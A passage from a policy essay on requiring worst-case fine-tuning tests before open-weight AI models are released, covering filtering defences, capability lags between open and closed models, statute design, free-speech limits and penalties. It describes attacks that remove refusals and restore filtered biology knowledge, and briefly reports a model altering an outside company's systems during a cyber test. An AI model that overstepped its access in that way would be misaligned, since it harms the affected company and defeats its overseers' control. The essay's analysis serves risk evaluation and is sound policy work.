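The attack was small, however. The training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $150 at the hourly price used above for the older H100, and somewhat more at current H200 prices. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend several thousand times as much. The model's main training stage used 500 billion tokens, so if the removed documents were of average length, the filter removed roughly 42 billion. The attackers put back less than 1 per cent of that. Most of the removed text was presumably harmless, since the researchers deliberately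 filtered too much, but the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded group could restore.

O'Brien and his team also tested their own defence, so the same caution about seeds and outside testers applies to their results. But they used more training steps and more distinct examples than any comparable earlier study they could find, and they released the models for others to attack. Casper and colleagues, who include several members of O'Brien's team, note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether collecting the right data would be a serious obstacle for an attacker.

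The filtered models regained the ability to answer dangerous questions when given relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers, with help from another language model, and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well with the summary. One unlearning method prevented this, but no defence they tested held up when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

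This was an easy version of the problem, because the summary contained the answer and a person could have read it. The researchers accept that a model adds little when its user could do the same search. It might add more if the answer were spread over fifty papers that a novice couldn't follow. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are also worse at searching for information about it. Human experts search better than novices in their own fields, and the same may well be true of models. If so, filtering would be more valuable than this experiment suggests.

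If a developer has filtered its model's training data, a release test must therefore let the tester give the model documents and a browser. Otherwise the test would measure only what the model remembers, and would understate what anyone with an internet connection could do with it. OpenAI's biology test included a browser.

The experiment also shows how unreliable the proxy tests are. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing at random. The researchers had to discard questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and they wrote a second version in which the model could not compare the options. Some attacks on the filtered models appeared to work on the multiple-choice version but failed on the second. The researchers suspect that those attacks taught the models to guess better.

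Researchers trained filtered models on deliberately incorrect biology, expecting them to become even less capable, but the models' scores often rose. Fine-tuning in a worst-case test could likewise make a model better at taking exams without making it more dangerous. The developer's test would then overstate the danger, although a company hoping to publish the weights would presumably look hard for this explanation of a high score.

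It is unclear how far these results apply to bigger models. Even the study's unfiltered model scored only around 50 per cent on the biology questions, while the Llama model scored 70. Casper and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer of a model the size of gpt-oss can't assume that removing 8 per cent of its documents would have the same effect.

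### How soon the comparison models change

A developer that justifies a release by comparison with other models is making a second forecast, about what attackers could otherwise use. This forecast goes out of date very quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

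AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work a data analyst could manage to work requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI then raised the limit on how much text a model could process per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, on a fuller set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed one. The estimated lag therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the token limit.

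The longer estimate comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network on which GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks knowledge of hacking or the persistence to carry out a long plan. This matters for the elicitation gap because better software around the model might fix poor persistence, as it might have done for gpt-oss.

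AISI's figures were out of date within weeks. It had identified GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. By 23 July, CAISI was reporting that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11.

The same arithmetic applies to o3, OpenAI's main reference model, which came out in April 2025. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, open-weight models would have matched it in cybersecurity between about October 2025 and February 2026, so the best of them would have stopped being "weaker than o3" two to six months after the release of gpt-oss. The dates are rough, and OpenAI's tests differed from AISI's.

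A developer's finding that its model adds little to what is already available becomes more reliable over time, because stronger open-weight models keep appearing and attackers have less reason to use the old one, while its finding that the model stays below an absolute threshold becomes less reliable as people find better ways to bring out the model's abilities. An official who reads the developer's report a year later could therefore accept its claim about marginal risk and still doubt its claim about absolute risk.

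Open models could also fall further behind again. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Kimi K3, released three months later, was still well behind the leaders.

AISI's estimate is also subject to an elicitation gap. The institute did little to optimise its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also did not retrain them, which anyone with the weights can keep doing. The published lag is probably the time an unmodified open model takes to catch up, and a modified one could catch up sooner.

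Price also affects what attackers can achieve. At their developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. It didn't get as far as GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, but an attacker with many cheap attempts can tolerate a low success rate if failure has no consequences.

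AISI tested only cybersecurity and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the 4-to-7-month figure is not a sound basis for predicting when open models will reach a given level in biology.

### Which actors, subjects and periods a test covers

Che and colleagues compare their approach to testing buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load. Release tests should be interpreted similarly. A test that imitates a well-funded team is fairly good evidence of what anyone with clearly less money and skill can achieve. It is much weaker evidence about equally strong teams, which may be luckier or have better data, and it gives only a minimum for what stronger teams can achieve.

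OpenAI's test should therefore predict well what a hobbyist or a small criminal group can achieve using only public tools and the official weights. The prediction fails for these groups too once a richer group has published an improved version of the model.

The evidence also varies by subject. It is best for written knowledge of biology, where models already have much of the ability and cheap methods uncover most of it. OpenAI's small gains from specialised training and the near-complete recoveries by Che's team support this. Confidence should be lower for laboratory troubleshooting, since gpt-oss scored far below the experts and a better data set might have raised its score considerably. The 2025 laboratory trial also showed that even an accurate forecast of a written score is a poor forecast of what a novice can do at the bench.

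In cybersecurity, developers' tests are less reliable predictors of what even people with little money can achieve, because those people can improve the software around the model and try again as often as they like. The Princeton-led team did so for less than $36. Kimi K3 completed only one run in ten attempts, so a test with fewer attempts could have missed that success. A developer's cybersecurity result can be trusted mainly where an attacker would get few chances, such as against a closely watched live system. OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of its fine-tuning test of gpt-oss, so the test provides no evidence about that risk.

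The hardest limit to set is how long a test result stays valid. Six months seems reasonable for a comparison with rival models in cybersecurity, though AISI's experience with Kimi K3 suggests that even this may be too long. No published study tracks how far outsiders raise one model's scores in the months after release, so any expiry date for the absolute estimate would be a guess based on falling training costs. OpenAI still has the weights of gpt-oss and all four biology tests, so it could replace this guess with a measurement by fine-tuning the model again with today's methods. The difference from the 2025 scores would show how much a year of progress in elicitation adds.

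## Writing the requirement into law

OpenAI tested gpt-oss voluntarily and seems to have wanted an accurate answer. A statute also has to work for a developer that would rather not find one. A simple clause might read:

> Before publishing a covered model's weights, a developer must fine-tune the model to find out how dangerous a realistic attacker could make it, and must publish a summary of the results.

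A company could obey this clause with weak tests. Suppose it wants to publish a strong model next week and decides that a realistic attacker is a student with one rented chip and a free weekend. Its staff fine-tune the model for a few hours on a public data set, which removes the refusals but makes the answers less coherent, and they don't check whether the model's general ability has survived. They give it one attempt at each hacking task, with basic tools and no browser. For biology, they choose a multiple-choice test on which most recent models score similarly. The company then publishes two paragraphs accurately reporting that the fine-tuned model was no more dangerous than comparable models, and uploads the weights an hour later.

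The clause would also treat honest tests of very different depth as equal. Both Thinking Machines and OpenAI, for example, would have satisfied it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how Thinking Machines, an American company, tested its Inkling models before publishing them in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, ran them on its biological, chemical and cybersecurity evaluations, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models. It says openly that it judged the release by marginal risk. But it doesn't describe trying to make the models better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

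### Which models the rule covers

A threshold based on computing power is the simplest to apply, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how many operations it will use. But it can miss capable models, as the American threshold probably does with gpt-oss. It can also miss models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes distillation as much more efficient than training from scratch, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

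Some proposals would also limit the requirement to companies above a certain size. Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A spending threshold is the usual answer to the objection that testing would be too expensive for small developers and universities. A $1 million test would add roughly a tenth to the computing cost of training the larger gpt-oss model, but it would cost a university five times what it had spent on training a $200,000 model.

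The objection is fair, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its weights are, because an attacker can use a start-up's model as easily as a large company's.

Covering models by capability would be more accurate. Amodei wants to test all "sufficiently capable" models and exempt weaker ones entirely, such as those from start-ups and academia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI also asked Congress in September for capability-based rules, including evaluation gates before deployment. But somebody would have to test a model first to find out whether the rules cover it.

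A short screening test would show which models need the full test. The developer would first remove the model's refusals, which could otherwise hide its ability, as they did in gpt-oss. It would then give the model a browser and run a few harmless proxy evaluations. The full test would be required only if the scores came near the threshold. The screen would probably cost thousands of dollars rather than millions, and exempting models below a low computing floor could spare hobbyists and most university laboratories even that. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights for President Biden, recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published.

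### Who specifies the attacker

A developer that defines the attacker for its own test can draw on what it knows about its model, and may think of an attack that no official would. But it can also make the test easier to pass by choosing a weak attacker, such as a student with a rented chip.

The legislature could instead specify the attacker's budget, skill and working time in the statute. Courts and companies would then know exactly what the law required. A budget in dollars would stay useful fairly well over time, because the same sum buys more training each year and the test would get stricter without amendment. The other details would become outdated sooner. A statute written before models could use browsers might not have required testing with one, and legislatures are slow to make technical corrections.

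Third, the law could require testing against an attacker at least as strong as the one described in an agency's current guidance. Özcan and colleagues think government AI safety institutes are well placed to set thresholds and testing methods. They suggest pairing the institutes with security agencies, which hold classified information about real threats. The institutes could then turn sensitive findings into guidance for developers without revealing the vulnerabilities. Tying the law to agency guidance looks like the best arrangement, because officials could update the attacker profile every year and developers would remain free to test against something stronger.

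This approach depends on an agency with enough staff to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework specified how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions that the rest of it depends on. A statute should therefore define a default attacker for the tests, perhaps the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, to apply until the agency publishes its own definition.

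### Who runs the test

Developers have the training systems and the people who know the model best, but they are also under pressure to launch on time. A government agency has no product to sell and may have classified information about weapons, but it would need to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. Private evaluators fall somewhere between the two, and their independence depends largely on who hires them.

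CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

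The ban on payment by result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but another remains if developers choose their evaluators, because a firm that keeps finding danger may not be hired again. The department could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and charging developers a standard fee. For the fine-tuning test, it is probably most practical for the developer to train the model and for an assigned evaluator to try to beat the developer's result on the developer's machines.

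The law must also say what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. The American AI Security Act would let the developer go ahead, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing. That is a reasonable default for a closed model, which the government can examine after launch, but a poor one for weights that nobody can recall. As a compromise, the law could let an official extend the deadline for an open release only with a judge's approval.

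### A duty to test, publish or pass

A bare duty to test is the easiest to pass into law and interferes least with companies. It would at least make developers find out what they were about to release, and investigators could use their records afterwards. A duty to publish the test report lets outsiders criticise the method, but it needs a waiting period to be useful. If the report had to appear 30 days before the weights, someone could point out a bad test while the developer could still change its mind about the release.

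Critics of publishing the test results worry that a table of worst-case scores could show attackers which model was worth their effort, even if it contained nothing about the training method. This objection is stronger against a law that only requires developers to publish scores than against one that also requires models to pass. If a dangerous model's weights may lawfully go online with its score, the score would help attackers find it. If a high score blocks release, the released models all score below the threshold, and a report on a withheld model is of little use to people who can't get the weights. Attackers can also run public tests on a published model themselves, so keeping ordinary scores secret would achieve little.

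A legal duty to pass the test before release can stop a dangerous model from being published, but it does the most damage if the test is wrong. Several proposals now include some power to block releases. Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to place a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under Anthropic's narrower draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

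The word "imminent" would be a problem in a rule for open weights. A fine-tuning test shows what an attacker could do with a model after weeks or months of work, and the developer could argue that a danger depending on someone else's future training run is not imminent. The rule should instead ask whether serious harm is reasonably foreseeable at any time after publication, since the government won't get another chance to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

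### Free-speech limits

In the United States, a developer could challenge a release condition under the First Amendment as a restriction on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

Other lawyers are more confident, in both directions. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and suggests aviation, drug and nuclear licensing as templates. On the other side, Barthold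 (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that people have a right to receive what a model produces, and that a developer's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are protected editorial decisions.

Barthold's argument would be strongest against a law that told developers what to remove from their training data. A fine-tuning rule could instead set a limit on what an attacker can get out of the model and let the developer decide how to stay below it. A developer whose model failed the test would still complain that the state had stopped it from publishing.

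Disclosure duties look safer, because in March 2026 a federal judge in California, Jesus Bernal, found that a state law on training data probably does not violate the First Amendment. The law, which xAI had challenged, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that the summary helps the public choose between models. That reasoning applies less well to a fine-tuning report, which mostly concerns what a criminal could do with the model rather than what a customer would get from it. The decision is also one district judge's view of the likely outcome, so it doesn't settle the matter.

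If the law requires developers to pass the tests, drafters could borrow from older censorship law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film. Anthropic's draft is similar in that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. A published threshold, short deadlines and a judge's decision would give a release condition a better chance of surviving if courts later treated weights as speech. These safeguards would also protect developers from arbitrary officials, which is worthwhile whatever the courts decide.

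### When a result expires

If the law set no expiry date for test results, a developer could test a model, keep it private for two years and then publish it using the old result. A fixed period of validity is easy to enforce, and lawmakers could base its length on how fast attacks get cheaper. If costs fall threefold a year, a developer could cover six months by testing with 1.7 times the assumed attacker's budget, and a full year with three times the budget. The law could let developers choose between a smaller test that expires sooner and a larger one that stays valid longer.

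Some events should make a test result expire early, such as further training of the model or the publication of a much better method of attack. It is hard to define what counts as a much better method, so an agency would have to announce when one has been published.

A failed result should expire too. Thinking Machines points out that a model a company holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. Under a marginal standard, its risk may also fall because other developers have published stronger models. After a set period, a developer should be able to submit a new test without proving that the old one was mistaken.

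The law could also require a new test a year after publication to warn defenders. Because of the cost, it could reasonably limit this requirement to models that came close to the threshold.

### People who fine-tune and republish

The law can't require everyone who alters a model to test it again. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Testing even one in a thousand of them would mean about 150 full tests.

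Williams and colleagues describe three ways to deal with these downstream developers. The law could place duties on them directly, place duties on the original developer, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability for harm. Direct duties apply to whoever creates the new risk, but that may be an individual with little money. Duties on the original developer are easier to enforce, but may encourage it to restrict harmless modifications. Williams and colleagues expect some rules for original developers to be necessary. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

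The law could require a new test from anyone who adapts a published model using more resources than the attacker in the original worst-case test, or who trains it on biology or hacking data that the attacker lacked. If the original developer has shown that an attacker with $1 million can't make the model dangerous, a company that spends $50,000 adapting it for legal work has probably not created a new danger and shouldn't have to test again. But a start-up that spends $2 million on biology training has gone beyond the tested attacker, so the original result no longer covers its version. This rule would also give original developers a commercial reason to test against stronger attackers, since their customers could then do more with the model without testing it themselves.

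Drafters need to define carefully whose computing power counts towards a threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A regulator might therefore argue that a small company became a frontier developer by making one substantial modification to a published model that already exceeded the threshold. A rule that counted only the modifier's own computing power would avoid this but would miss dangerous modifications that take little computing power.

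### Penalties for a deliberately weak test

A small fixed fine won't deter a company with a valuable product. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to its developer, and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will prove the developer deliberately ran a weak test. A $1 million fine, the maximum per violation in California's SB 53, would cost the developer $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain.

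Legislators have proposed larger penalties. S.2938 would set a minimum of $1 million a day, which Biometric Update considers enough to affect even the largest companies. Anthropic's framework would tie civil penalties to a company's global annual revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Neither would worry a start-up with no revenue and little money to lose. Losing the right to run its own tests might deter such a company more, because an assigned evaluator would then have to test its next release at the company's expense.

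Proving that a test was deliberately weak will be harder than setting the penalty, because fine-tuning often fails for innocent reasons and a company can always say that it tried. A more practical standard would compare the test with the developer's commercial work. If a company uses an advanced RL system and thousands of chips to make its model better at programming, but runs only a few hours of training on one chip to see whether the model could help an attacker, an official wouldn't need to prove intent. The law would have to require developers to keep records of both, and a named executive could sign a statement that the test used the company's best available methods within the attacker's stated limits.

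Results after release could also trigger an investigation. If an outside team with fewer resources than the assumed attacker gets a score much higher than the developer's, officials would have reason to ask for the company's records. They should not treat this as proof of bad faith, since one of many outside teams can beat the developer by luck. Protecting employees who report a weak test would probably help more than any statistical trigger, since they would know what the company chose not to try.

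### Developers outside the law's reach

A national law binds only developers within its jurisdiction. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. If only American companies had to pass a test, attackers might use a Chinese model instead.

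Amodei accepts much of this. He wants to test whether open models are more dangerous rather than assume an answer. He writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open weights, although wanting to keep technology at home is a different motive from wanting to make it safe.

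Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a fine-tuning test, because it sells closed models and the test would burden rivals that publish weights more than it would burden Anthropic. Amodei says that bans on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this has never been his goal, and he supports exempting less capable models. This interest is a good reason to check the details of any rule Anthropic proposes, such as the cost of the test and the level of the threshold, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

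MacCarthy (2026), who teaches at Georgetown University, thinks national law can achieve more on its own. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he calls for any American review of frontier models to include open weights, with a ban on models that fail. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and he argues that a later version should not be exempt from review just because Meta planned to publish its weights. He thinks the rule could be enforced because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. Compliance could also be a condition of access to the American market, which would give the United States leverage in its talks with China.

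The ban would probably work against ordinary users and companies, and therefore against many novices. It would work less well against the expert attackers that a worst-case test imitates, since each of them needs only one copy. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, but a file, unlike a gun, can be copied for free. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A hosting site is one, provided that the law applies before the model is uploaded. The site could refuse to host a covered model without a valid test report, wherever its developer was based.

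MacCarthy is less convincing on another objection. Critics say that safety controls on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation, which is true but gives an official no way to judge an open release. A better answer is to test the model after its safeguards have been removed.

### Defenders, competition and staged release

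The best-known case against special restrictions is the open letter of July 2026. Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models, reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and give customers control of their data. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws a closed company would miss.

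These are substantial arguments, and many of the people making them would also profit from open weights. The signatories include Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to whoever runs the models, and Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power. Others publish open models or invest in companies that use them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter and OpenAI signed later. As with Anthropic, a financial interest is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

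The letter is compatible with some forms of mandatory testing, since it favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red-teaming. But it also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, this would rule out requiring models to pass a test before release, because such a test measures an ability that nobody has yet used. If a developer of open weights waits for demonstrated harm, it loses its only chance to prevent that harm.

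*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues, as an alternative, that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Monitoring by them would be a useful addition, since many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. But it would not stop an attacker who runs the weights on private hardware, as a well-funded attacker probably would.

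Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and patch it. Amodei worries that biology will favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He would settle such questions by testing. A fine-tuning test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could make vaccines, so an official would need other evidence about defence.

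A release condition can also allow defenders to use a model before its weights are published. Thinking Machines describes giving vetted defenders early access, then letting them fine-tune the model on the company's servers, before publishing the weights. Defenders who must keep their data on their own machines would still have to wait, as would small companies that the developer hadn't invited. For them, a delay of a few months is a real drawback of the rule.

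The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a reward instead of a penalty. Large AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would increase the supply of American open models and make passing the evaluations a condition of release, at least for companies that wanted the safe harbour. The free-speech objection would also be weaker because companies would choose to join.

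The schedule could create pressure to pass a model, though. A company that owed the public a model by a certain date would want it to pass, and so would an institute or agency that wanted the policy to succeed. The agreement would need to let a company miss a release after a bad result without losing its protection. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow. There might be none for a while if a strong Chinese model was itself too dangerous to match.

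Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose replacing the choice between open and closed models with tiers of access. Most models, including many already published, could remain fully open. A model above a safety threshold but with clear scientific value could go only to verified researchers, as sensitive medical data in the UK Biobank does, or stay in a controlled environment where researchers could use it without handling the weights. This middle tier resembles the restricted release that Tse and colleagues suggest for borderline models.

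The tiers depend on standards that governments have mostly not written, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that formal international certification is slow compared with AI development. They want safety institutes in different countries to agree on interim standards. They also accept that future models may become too capable for any tier of open release, which would leave most of the world without direct access to those models. A law requiring models to pass the fine-tuning tests before release would have the same effect if models kept improving and defences did not.
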